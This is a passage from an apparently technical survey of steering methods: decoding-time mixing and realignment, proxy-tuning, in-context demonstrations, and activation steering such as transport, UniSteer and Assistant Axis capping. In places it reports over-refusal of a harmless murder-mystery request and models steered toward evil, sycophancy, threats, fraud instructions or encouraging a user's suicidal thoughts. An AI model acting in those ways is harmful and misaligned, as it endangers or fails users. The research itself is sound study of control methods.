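Flow Reversal Steering can also make good actions worse. On 90 LIBERO tasks, the unaided policy succeeded 30.8 percent of the time. When Tang and colleagues steered it with the actions of an expert policy that succeeds 93.9 percent of the time, it succeeded only 50 percent of the time. To their surprise, success rose substantially when they added random noise to the noise vector found by the reversal. Recovering the exact vector is evidently less important than finding the right region.

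The correction makes a movement more plausible for the scene, but may not make it more appropriate for the task. For example, when the robot held a bowl, one direction steered it toward putting the bowl on the plate, as instructed, and another steered it toward the top of a cabinet. Both were "reasonable" behaviours for the policy, so whoever gave the direction chose between them.

Steered episodes can also be used to improve the robot's performance without steering. For each of six tasks on a real arm, Tang and colleagues took ten successful episodes, in each of which a person had steered with at most 40 key presses. They trained a small network on these episodes to produce the noise vectors. Training took less than a minute per task and did not change the large policy's weights. Average success with nobody steering rose by 60 percentage points. Ordinary imitation of the same episodes, in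 which a small network produced the movements itself, failed completely. Tang and colleagues think the noise network did better because, when it makes a mistake in an unfamiliar situation, the large policy still turns its output into a plausible movement.

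## Decoding toward demonstrations

A robot's diffusion policy produces a movement without listing how probable each alternative was, so the copilots had to approach the reference distribution by adding noise or by running the generator backwards. Language models do list probabilities for the next token. *Decoding* turns those probabilities into text, and a program can steer it by mixing in probabilities from a second source that reflects the reference data, so it doesn't need to add noise to a draft before correcting it.

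### Arithmetic and geometric mixing

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, and a second model, trained on reference answers, assigns its own probabilities to the same three. Let p(y) be the first model's probability for an answer y, q(y) the reference probability and λ the blending strength. *Arithmetic mixing* averages the probabilities:

$$m(y) = (1-\lambda)\,p(y) + \lambda\,q(y)$$

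*Geometric mixing* averages their logarithms, which amounts to multiplying powers of the probabilities:

$$m(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1-\lambda}\,q(y)^{\lambda}}{Z}$$

Z is the sum of the numerators over all the answers, so that the results add up to one. At equal weight (λ = 0.5), the two formulas give:

| Answer | Model | Reference | Arithmetic mix | Geometric mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
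| B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.425 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.16 |

For answer A, the geometric calculation is √(0.70 × 0.10) = 0.265, divided by a Z of 0.774.

The mixes are fairly similar here, but they differ much more when one source gives an answer a probability near zero. Suppose the reference probability of A drops to 0.001, and B and C share the rest in the same ratio as before. The arithmetic mix still gives A 35 percent, because it keeps half of the model's 0.70 regardless of the reference probability. The geometric mix gives A less than 5 percent, because it multiplies the two probabilities, and a product is close to zero whenever one of its factors is. This helps keep out harmful answers, but it also suppresses good answers that the reference data lack.

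*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference in terms of KL divergence. The arithmetic mix minimises the average divergence from the two sources to the mix, which is large if the mix gives too little probability to something that is likely under either source. The geometric mix minimises the average divergence from the mix to the sources, which is large if the mix gives too much probability to something that is very unlikely under either source.

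They also point out a limit on averaging. If a program mixes whole answers from two sources arithmetically, the mix's accuracy is the average of theirs, so it can't exceed that of the better source. The same holds for any other yes-or-no property. For example, an even mix of a model that deceives in 30 percent of its answers and one that deceives in 10 percent will deceive in 20 percent. Geometric mixing can do better than both sources. If two models are each right 40 percent of the time and never make the same mistake, the right answer is the only one both can give, so the geometric mix always picks it. If both models could make the same mistake, the mix could make it too.

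Chan and colleagues tested several kinds of mixing with three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks such as school mathematics, database queries and sorting words. They mixed either two models or two prompts for one model. Methods that favour agreement, such as the product, did better than averaging and usually beat the better of the two sources. The exception was a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

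The blending strength can also exceed 1. The arithmetic formula can then produce invalid probabilities, such as −0.5 for answer A at λ = 2. The geometric formula still gives valid ones, with 0.004 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.55 for C. C is now the most probable answer, although it was not in either source, because extrapolation favours answers with a high ratio of reference probability to model probability. This ratio is 6 for C and 2.4 for B.

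### Changing the strength of alignment after training

Training on a reward normally includes a KL divergence penalty, weighted by a number β. A large β leaves the model nearly unchanged, while a small one lets it exploit flaws in the reward. Finding a good β by trial and error means training a new model for every value. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses geometric mixing to avoid this retraining.

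Let π₀ be the starting model (the "reference model" in papers on alignment training) and r(y) the reward for an answer. The best possible result of training with penalty β is

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Training thus multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. Mixing the starting model and the tuned model geometrically gives

$$\pi_0(y)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_\beta(y)^{\lambda} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_0(y)^{\lambda}\,e^{\,\lambda r(y)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/(\beta/\lambda)}$$

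The right-hand side is the best result of training with penalty β/λ. An even mix (λ = 0.5) therefore matches a model trained with twice the penalty, and λ = 2 matches one trained with half. If tuning multiplied the odds of one answer over another by four, λ = 0.5 multiplies them by two and λ = 2 by sixteen. Mixing doesn't require access to the reward, because the ratio between the two models already contains it.

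This result is exact for whole answers, provided that training actually reached the optimum. In practice, though, Z is a sum over every text the model could write, which no one can compute. Liu and colleagues therefore mix one token at a time:

$$\text{next-token probabilities} = \text{softmax}\big[\lambda\,h_\beta + (1-\lambda)\,h_0\big]$$

where h₀ and h_β are the logits of the two models and softmax turns logits into probabilities that add up to one. The program now rescales at every token instead of once per answer, which can change the result.

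A simplified version of an example by Chan and colleagues shows how. A program mixes a model's continuations of "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Suppose the first word after either prompt is equally likely to be "Carl" or "a", and "Carl" is always followed by "Sagan". After "a", the physicist prompt gives "scientist" 90 percent of the time and "novelist" 10 percent, and the author prompt does the reverse. An even geometric mix of whole answers gives "Carl Sagan" a probability of 62.5 percent, because the prompts agree on that answer but disagree on the ones that start with "a". Mixing token by token gives it only 50 percent, because it sets the first word's probabilities without accounting for the later disagreement.

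In the real experiment, which used 200 completions from the small model GPT-2, token-level mixing gave too much weight to bland phrases such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Chan and colleagues then checked both sets of probabilities against a prompt that asked for a favourite "physicist and author". The correlation was 0.958 for whole-answer mixing, while the 0.090 for token-level mixing was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

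Writing several drafts in parallel can reduce the error. At intervals, a program compares each draft's probability under the intended mix with its probability under the shortcut, then replaces drafts that the shortcut made too probable with copies of better ones. Chan and colleagues used ten drafts. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) applies the same technique where the second source is a rule that an answer either passes or fails. In that case, whole-answer mixing means writing complete answers and discarding those that fail, which the parallel drafts approximate with much less computation.

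The token-level shortcut seems to do less damage in realignment. Liu and colleagues compared it with full retraining for summarizing Reddit posts, at values of λ from 0.5 to 10. The realigned and retrained models did about equally well when a large language model judged their summaries of 1,000 posts. A starting model and its tuned version probably differ in their predictions at far fewer tokens than a model does when given two prompts about different professions.

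They also prompted a 7-billion-parameter chat model for instructions on making a fake credit card. At λ = 0, the response listed the steps. At λ = 1/6, it included a statement against crime but still gave a general overview. At λ = 1, it strongly advised against the idea, and at λ = 10, it was a warning with words run together.

More recent work tries to avoid running two models at once. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* trains a single model to imitate the mix. The experiment started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and DeepScaleR, a version of it that another team had trained further on mathematics. Training the single model to imitate their mix took 200 steps.

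| λ | Correct on AIME 2024 | Correct on MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 30.00% | 80.23% | none |
| 0.5 | 38.33% | 83.70% | 17.42% |
| 1.5 | 41.25% | 85.20% | 37.48% |
| 5 | 31.25% | 83.95% | 47.83% |
| 10 | 29.58% | 81.58% | 50.83% |

DeepScaleR itself scored 37.50 and 85.20 percent and wrote 33.86 percent fewer tokens than the starting model. Moderate extrapolation therefore shortened solutions without lowering accuracy. The small lead on AIME means little because it has only 30 problems. Further extrapolation kept shortening the reasoning but lost most of the accuracy gain. This suggests that brevity and correctness were separate effects of the extra training, and that λ amplified both until they conflicted.

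A second method in the same paper keeps λ adjustable while the model is in use. It adds a trainable copy of the model's bottom layer, so one network produces both sets of logits. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned on AI-generated preference data, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, rose from 8.3 percent at λ = 0 to 45.1 percent at 1 and 50.8 percent at 1.5. But the score for the model's second reply in a conversation fell from 7.01 to 6.70 and then to 5.94. The paper attributes this drop to the preference data, which contain only single exchanges. That can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary mixing with a model fully tuned on the same data scored 8.28 on second replies at λ = 2. The added layer probably contributed.

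The same interpolation works in image diffusion models. At each denoising step, *DeRaDiff* mixes two normal distributions geometrically. If their variances are equal, the result is a normal distribution whose mean lies a fraction λ of the way from one mean to the other. In 15 comparisons with λ between 0 and 1, its images' scores on an automatic measure of quality differed from those of retrained models by 0.00036 on average, about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation. *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method that can also blend models tuned for different rewards, such as beauty and faithfulness to the prompt.

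### Adding demonstrations without tuning the large model

Realignment requires a tuned version of the model. Demonstrations can also influence decoding without one, and the simplest way is to put them in the prompt. Let D be a set of demonstrations, x the user's request and ℓ a logit. A program can compare the model's predictions with and without the demonstrations and scale the difference:

$$\ell(y\mid x) + \gamma\,\big[\ell(y\mid D,x) - \ell(y\mid x)\big]$$

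This is geometric mixing again, between the model with demonstrations and the model without them. At γ = 0, the demonstrations have no effect. At γ = 1, the formula reduces to ordinary *in-context learning*, where a model continues a prompt that contains examples. Above 1, it exaggerates the changes the examples make. Image generators routinely use this contrast, called classifier-free guidance, to follow a written prompt more closely, and Liu and colleagues mention its use for text. The experiments with prompted demonstrations described below all use γ = 1, so they don't test the exaggerated form.

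Another approach is to tune a small model on the demonstrations and add the resulting change to a large model's logits:

$$\ell_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,\big[\ell_{\text{small, tuned}} - \ell_{\text{small, untuned}}\big]$$

Suppose a large model has a 5 percent chance of refusing a request, or odds of 1 to 19. If tuning multiplied the small model's odds of refusing by nine, the formula at α = 1 gives the large model odds of 9 to 19, or a 32 percent chance of refusing. At α = 2, the chance is 81 percent.

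*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) tests this method, known since 2024 as proxy-tuning, on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The small pair is OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, tuned and untuned. Because Llama and OLMo split text into tokens differently, the paper first converts their predictions into probabilities for single bytes. The combination consistently beat both the untuned large model and the tuned small one. The method builds on work from 2021 onward that adds the logits of "expert" models and subtracts those of "anti-experts".

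*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) uses small models to keep a large one from drawing on later knowledge when it analyses the past. Its formula can recover the tuning target exactly if the difference between the target and the large model is linear in the logits, and if the small models and α are chosen correctly. Otherwise it only approximates the target. For such cases, the paper also tries forbidding the k tokens that the unwanted small model favours most over the other small model.

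*Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) does without the small models and calculates the shift from the demonstrations themselves:

$$z_t^{(j+1)} = z_t^{(j)} + \eta\sum_s M_{t\leftarrow s}\,r_s^{(j)}$$

Here $z_t$ holds the logits at position t of the new answer, $r_s$ is the model's error at position s of a demonstration, $M_{t\leftarrow s}$ sets how much of the correction for that error carries over to t, and η is the step size. Under the paper's assumptions, one round approximates one step of fine-tuning. Further rounds reuse the same M, which is reasonable only while the total change remains small, so the method is limited to modest corrections.

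Finally, a program can select different demonstrations for each request. It searches a collection of example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ for the K whose requests are most similar to x, and then samples from

$$y \sim p(y \mid d_1,\ldots,d_K, x), \qquad d_i=(x_i,y_i)$$

*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the choice of examples as the most important factor in how well in-context learning works. In *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026), a robot policy given 20 demonstrations for each of eight unfamiliar tasks succeeded in 26.2 percent of attempts. With demonstrations of a different task, it succeeded in 0.6 percent.

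For chat models, the similarity of examples may matter less than their quality. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared examples retrieved from 800,000 pairs of instructions and responses with a fixed prompt, which contained three carefully written examples and instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. The table shows the scores, from 1 to 5, that OpenAI models gave an untuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters.

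| Prompt | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 |
| Plain fixed examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 1.97 |
| Retrieved examples | 3.98 | 4.00 | 2.17 |
| Three written examples, with instructions | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 |
| Eight written examples, with instructions | 4.08 | 4.09 | 4.97 |
| None, but using the tuned chat version | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 |

Retrieval helped with ordinary requests but did little for safety, probably because the answers to similar requests in the collection weren't always worth copying. By contrast, one of the three written examples paired a question about torturing a friend who had stolen money with an answer that explained the ethical problem and suggested alternatives.

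### Style, refusals, facts or choices?

These gains could mean that demonstrations improve what a model does, or only that they make its answers sound better. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the two. They took an untuned Llama 2 model and trained only its last layer, which converts the network's final activations into logits, to imitate the tuned chat version. The rest of the network stayed as it was, so the change could affect the choice of words but not the computation that came before. The results for the 13-billion-parameter model were:

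| Test | Untuned | Last layer only | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Answers both truthful and informative | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Toxicity | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmfulness (lowest score is 1) | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Changing only the last layer removed all the measured toxicity and harm. It also produced more than half of the improvement in mathematics and truthfulness, partly because it made the model set out its work in steps. In one problem about the price of pastries, the altered model used the tuned model's layout but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The tuned model got the correct total, $694.

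Refusals therefore seem easy to transfer. Reattaching the altered layer also restored 88 percent of the effect after further fine-tuning had destroyed a model's safety training. But a model that refuses too readily can also score well on tests of harmful requests. Lin and colleagues found that a tuned Llama 2 model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

Comparing individual tokens gives a similar result. Lin and colleagues took answers from a tuned model and checked how the untuned version ranked the tuned model's token at each position. On average, it ranked that token first at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. The largest changes involved words such as "However", "sorry" and "cannot". Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment training mostly teaches a style.

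That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The untuned model predicted each token after seeing the tuned model's answer up to that point. Once an answer begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot", almost any language model will continue with a refusal, so the later words count as unchanged. The word "cannot" is one token in a hundred, but it determines whether the user gets help. Counting changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the behaviour changed, especially if an answer has a critical window.

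*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) used a small number of stylistic tokens, such as "Sure", to steer an untuned Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, which wrote most of each answer itself. These tokens narrowed the model's likely continuations to a range typical of aligned models. The experiments measured how predictable the text was, not how good it was.

Lin and colleagues' results also leave unclear how much the examples themselves contributed to safety. With a prompt containing just one example, about renewable energy, an untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 4.88 for safety, compared with 1.50 without the prompt. That example contains no refusal for the model to copy, so the instruction to be harmless, or the example's polite tone, may account for most of the improvement.

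Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested style and content separately by swapping the answers in the examples. The scores below, on a scale from 1 to 10, are for the first replies of an untuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

| Answers in the prompt's examples | Three examples | Six examples |
|---|---|---|
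| No examples at all | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Correct | 6.95 | 7.81 |
| From another question of the same type | 6.26 | 5.49 |
| From a question of a different type | 3.73 | 4.36 |

Answers in the wrong style did the most harm. But answers in a suitable style with the wrong content were no better than no examples, and with six examples they were clearly worse, so style alone can't explain the benefit. The 7.81 is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose three of the six examples for their effect on this same benchmark.

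Part of the apparent success of prompted examples came from the decoding settings. An untuned Mistral model that always picked the most probable token scored 6.61 without examples and 7.00 with them. Adding examples helped only up to about 10 to 30 of them. With the prompt by Lin and colleagues, the untuned GPT-4 averaged 6.50, compared with 8.99 for the tuned version. Most of that gap came from second replies, which the examples didn't demonstrate. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two exchanges each, Llama's score for second replies rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

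Robots provide better evidence about choices, because an arm that only imitates the manner of a demonstration still fails the task. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), an agent based on GPT-6 Astra controlled two grippers directly and had to stand a frame upright against a pen holder. It succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts without a demonstration and in 13 of 20 with one. The demonstration changed the agent's plan. Without it, the agent repeatedly adjusted its approach and the angle of its wrist. It used both grippers together to hold and move the frame in 17 attempts with the demonstration and in 1 without.

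This doesn't happen reliably. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which single demonstrations brought no overall gain when a language model controlled the robot directly. The GPT-6 Astra agent also had to fit a gear between two others, and it succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts both with and without a demonstration. With the demonstration, it carried the gear to the right place and lowered it instead of leaving it outside the assembly area, but in 15 of the 20 attempts it still didn't complete any scored stage of the task.

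## Interpolating activations

Mixing probabilities affects only the last step of a language model's computation. Researchers can also intervene earlier by changing the activations the model uses to compute those probabilities. They most often do this by adding a steering vector, which they usually calculate from two sets of contrasting examples.

Suppose we want a more polite model. A program runs the model on polite replies and on rude ones, and records the activations at one layer. It then subtracts the average rude activation from the average polite one:

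$$v = \bar h_{\text{polite}} - \bar h_{\text{rude}}$$

What the two sets share, such as grammar and subject matter, mostly cancels out. But if the polite replies are also longer, the vector v will push the model toward longer replies too. As the model writes, the program adds αv to the activation at every token, where α sets the strength. Computing v takes little data. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, used 72 examples with each concept and 72 without it.

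### Adding, averaging and transporting

Adding a steering vector, h + αv, is not interpolation, because the formula contains no destination. A larger α simply moves the activation further. Interpolation toward the average reference activation m is

$$(1-\lambda)\,h + \lambda\,m$$

and it arrives at m when λ is 1. *Transport* maps the whole spread of source activations onto the whole spread of reference activations. If T(h) is the place in the reference distribution that corresponds to h, the partly transported activation is

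$$(1-\lambda)\,h + \lambda\,T(h), \qquad T(h) = m_b + \frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma_a}\,(h-m_a)$$

The formula for T applies to each entry of the activation separately and is exact for normal distributions. Here $m_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of the source, and $m_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are those of the reference.

For an example with two entries, let the first measure rudeness and the second the subject of the text. In rude text, rudeness has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. In the polite reference text it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The subject has mean 1 and the same spread in both. The steering vector is then (−4, 0), and the three operations change two rude activations as follows:

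| Operation | (6, 3), half strength | (6, 3), full strength | (2, −1), half strength | (2, −1), full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the vector | (4, 3) | (2, 3) | (0, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| Averaging with the reference mean | (3, 2) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Transport | (3.5, 3) | (1, 3) | (0.5, −1) | (−1, −1) |

At full strength, averaging sends both activations to the same point, which erases the subject the model was writing about. Adding the vector keeps the subject but also the wide spread of rude text, leaving both activations two standard deviations from the polite mean. Transport puts them one standard deviation from it, just as they were one standard deviation from the rude mean. Tripling the steering vector moves (6, 3) to (−6, 3), far outside the range of the polite examples.

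*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) uses transport to compare many earlier methods. If the source and the reference have the same spread, T(h) is h + v, and partial transport becomes h + λv. Ordinary steering is therefore a special case of transport that assumes equal spreads. In a small Gemma model, the team found that the spreads for toxic and harmless sentences differ.

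Their own method uses a few hundred sentences to fit a straight-line map for every entry. It sorts the source values and the reference values, pairs them in order and finds the line that best predicts one from the other. It fits one layer at a time, since changing an early layer alters the inputs of all later ones. The table compares it with a constant shift on two tests: how often the model continued 1,000 provocative prompts with toxic text, and how often it chose the true answer in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

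| Method | Toxic, Gemma 2 2B | Toxic, Llama 3 8B | True answers, Gemma 2 2B | True answers, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 5.80% | 21.05% | 25.46% |
| Constant shift | 0.54% | 1.38% | 25.07% | 32.88% |
| Straight-line map | 0.56% | 1.35% | 26.00% | 33.22% |

Matching the spread made little difference here. Both methods also slightly lowered Gemma's score on a general knowledge test, from 53.1 percent to 51.6 percent with the shift and 51.3 percent with the map.

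Transport's clearer advantage is that its strength setting, λ, has a stable meaning. In an experiment that made Gemma write about chosen concepts, the straight-line map worked best at λ ≈ 1, where 87 percent of sentences contained the concept. The constant shift worked best at about 2.5, and another vector-addition method needed about 5. An operator who must find the right strength by trial for each model and trait may easily overshoot.

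### Repairing activations after strong steering

Luo and colleagues observed that a steering vector often needs to be at least as long as the activation itself to have the desired effect. If the two are at right angles, adding a vector of equal length makes the activation 41 percent longer and turns it by 45 degrees. The later layers of the network were not trained on such inputs. When the team steered a Llama model toward positive sentiment with a vector 1.2 times as long as the average activation, the model continued the text "as a young child," by repeating that it had been a very good student.

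Their remedy, the *Generative Latent Prior*, is the diffusion model trained on one billion activations from web text. It models the network's middle layer, and training took at most 5.6 days on a single graphics processor. To repair a steered activation, a program rescales each entry to the mean and variance that are normal for it, which gives a vector z, and mixes it evenly with Gaussian noise:

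$$z_{0.5} = 0.5\,z + 0.5\,\epsilon$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps. The program undoes the rescaling and puts the result back into the network. This is the *SDEdit* procedure applied to an activation instead of an image.

Why doesn't the repair simply undo the steering? If activations followed a normal distribution and the denoiser were perfect, the result would keep, on average, a fraction

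$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{v+1}}$$

of its distance from the mean in any direction where ordinary activations have variance v. (This is more than the v/(v+1) that the earlier formula gives for equal parts signal and noise, because this denoiser adds no fresh noise along the way.) The fraction is 98 percent for a variance of 25, 71 percent for a variance of 1 and 10 percent for a variance of 0.01. A push in a direction where ordinary texts differ a lot, as they probably do in sentiment, would mostly survive. A push in a direction where they hardly differ would mostly disappear.

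The repair also disturbs activations that need no repair. When Luo and colleagues noised and denoised ordinary activations, Llama's loss in predicting text rose by 0.051. The loss rose by 0.086 in the chat version, whose activations the denoiser was not trained on. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that splits activations into many separate features and reassembles them, raised the loss by about 0.2 in both models.

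Luo and colleagues tested the repair on three kinds of steering. For each, they varied the steering strength and compared the strength of the trait with the fluency of the text. They report most of the results as curves rather than single scores.

- For sentiment, they completed 1,000 openings with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The repair gave a better trade-off when they steered toward positive sentiment and also when they steered toward negative sentiment. In a smaller Llama, denoisers trained with more computation did better.
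- For features, they took 500 random directions from a sparse autoencoder, each with a written description such as "specific proper nouns and significant dates". At similar fluency, the repaired text matched the descriptions better.
- For personas, they took steering vectors for three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper, and applied them to the chat model. The repaired text showed all three traits more strongly at the same fluency.

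The repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation, though the repaired text was still not good. In the published examples of the evil persona, text steered at strength 3 with the repair scores 34 out of 100 for fluency, the same as text steered at strength 2 without it. When asked about privacy, the model steered without the repair produced a garbled boast about its supreme knowledge, while the repaired version wrote a long and fairly coherent threat to exploit the reader's every move and secret wish.

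Web pages contain cruel text, such as villains' speeches, so repairing an activation that a steering vector has pushed toward cruelty makes it more typical of cruel text. The repair's value for safety therefore depends entirely on the steering that comes before it, and it would be equally useful for making a model harmful or harmless.

### From one description to another

The Generative Latent Prior has a single reference distribution for all text. In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a flow model that also takes a written description as input, so each description has its own reference distribution. They collected about 270,000 examples with labels such as helpful, sycophantic or evil, turned the labels into short descriptions such as "Be evil", and paired these with the activations the examples produce in the model to be steered.

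To edit an activation, UniSteer first runs the flow backwards toward noise, conditioned on a description of the current text. It then runs the flow forwards, conditioned on a description of the desired text. The strength λ sets how far back the first run goes, from 0, which leaves the activation unchanged, to 1, which takes it all the way to noise. Because the descriptions differ, the two runs follow different flows, unlike in Flow Reversal Steering, the robot method. The correction therefore doesn't depend on numerical error.

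A calculation in one dimension shows what the edit does. Let activations under the source description have mean 4, those under the target description have mean 0, and both have variance 1. With exact flows, an activation of 5 becomes

$$1 + \frac{4\,(1-\lambda)}{\sqrt{\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2}}$$

At λ = 1 the result is 1, which is as far above the target mean as 5 was above the source mean, so full-strength UniSteer is a form of transport in this example. But the activation doesn't move in proportion to λ. At λ = 0.5, which Shi and colleagues used for personality traits and truthfulness, the result is 3.83, only 29 percent of the way from 5 to 1. They also amplify the description's effect with classifier-free guidance, and they tuned its strength separately for each model and test.

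The table compares UniSteer with an ordinary steering vector. The trait score is the average of the scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, from 0 to 100, so a high score means the method was effective at producing these traits. The score excludes answers too incoherent to judge. Truthfulness is the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative.

| Model | Trait score: none | Vector | UniSteer | Truthful: none | Vector | UniSteer |
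|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.37 | 67.33 | 72.03 | 63.95 | 65.27 | 68.01 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.10 | 28.00 | 77.67 | 54.40 | 56.73 | 71.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.10 | 80.67 | 81.75 | 85.91 | 81.53 | 90.80 |

UniSteer did better than the vector in every case, though on the largest model its trait score was barely higher. The vector made that model less truthful than it was without steering. On the two smaller models, other learned methods beat UniSteer on truthfulness, scoring 72.50 on Llama and 73.90 on Qwen.

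Following several instructions at once proved harder. When a request contained up to ten formatting and wording rules, the share of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's answers that obeyed them all rose only from 10.44 to 13.05 percent. With up to five rules, it stayed at 21.49 percent. Shi and colleagues suggest that editing can disturb a model that already behaves as it should. They did not test long answers, multi-turn conversations or complex reasoning, and they warn that the method could amplify deception or harmful personas as easily as truthfulness.

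### Holding a model to its usual character

Both methods so far change every activation they are applied to. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) proposed intervening only when a chat model leaves its normal range. The reference here is the helpful character that the model's developers trained it to play.

To find the direction that separates this character from others, the team had three open models play 275 roles, including consultants, ghosts and pirates, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average of the roles from the average for the model's default behaviour. The result is the *Assistant Axis*, a steering vector for how much a model's behaviour resembles its default. Models stayed near the Assistant end during simulated conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in conversations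 with distressed users and in philosophical discussions about AI, even though no one was trying to trick them.

*Activation capping* raises an activation's position along the axis to a minimum τ if it is lower:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

Here v has length 1 and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along v. If v is (1, 0) and τ is 5, the activation (2, 3) becomes (5, 3), while (7, 3) is unchanged. The team set τ at about the position of an average Assistant answer and applied the cap at eight neighbouring layers of Qwen3 32B and sixteen of Llama 3.3 70B.

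They tested the cap on 1,100 prompts that asked the models to adopt a harmful character and then help with something harmful. It reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on the same kinds of test, so the figure may be a little optimistic. In a separate simulated conversation, uncapped Llama drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping lessened this.

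The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the Assistant, but only the demon was much more likely to help with harmful requests, so distance from the Assistant does not measure harm. Capping works because earlier training made the Assistant end reliably harmless. If the developers had trained a worse character, the cap would hold the model to that character instead.

The axis also depends on the language in which researchers measure it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure for Qwen3 32B in 31 languages. They compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. Two separate English measurements had a similarity of 0.969, but the similarity to English was only 0.911 for Spanish and 0.378 for Swahili. Languages with less text on the web generally differed more from English,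 but Chinese was the main exception, at 0.62.

This makes an English threshold unsuitable for other languages. In all 30 tested, the model's average default activation was already below the English minimum, so the cap would change ordinary answers that were fine, most of all in languages with little text. Simple steering transferred better. Across nine languages, steering strongly toward the Assistant cut harmful answers to a role-playing attack from 51.1 to 22.9 percent, and the English axis worked nearly as well as each language's own. No one checked the machine translations, which adds some uncertainty for the rarer languages.

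### How reliably steering works

Prompting is a strong alternative to steering activations if the aim is simply to make a model behave in a certain way. Wu and colleagues tested steering methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts for each of several layers. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0. Prompting did best and fine-tuning came second. Only one steering method, a vector trained with the model's own language-modelling loss, was competitive with these two.

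Sparse autoencoders did poorly on this benchmark, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that they can do better than the test showed. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose and describe the features, steering performed nearly as well as a standard form of fine-tuning. Choosing the wrong direction may therefore explain some of steering's apparent failure, but this way of choosing a better one requires labelled data, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

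Average scores also hide many individual failures. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measures how far a vector shifts a model's preference between two possible answers. The vectors moved the average in the right direction, but between 29 and 43 percent of cases moved the wrong way, depending on the kind of prompts used to compute the vector. For the six traits hardest to steer, about half of the cases moved the wrong way, which is no better than chance.

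Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied why steering is unreliable, using 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. A steering vector is an average of many differences between paired examples. Steering tends to work when those differences point in similar directions and is unreliable when they point in many, because the average then describes few of them well. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple for some traits. Checking how closely the differences align is easy, because it needs only the examples used to build the vector. But the model appears to be Llama 2 7B, which is old, so the failure rates may not hold for current models.

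Braun also cites earlier findings that vectors work less well when the prompt differs from the prompts used to compute them. In his own comparison, seven styles of prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Changing the prompts didn't make the hard-to-steer traits easier to steer.

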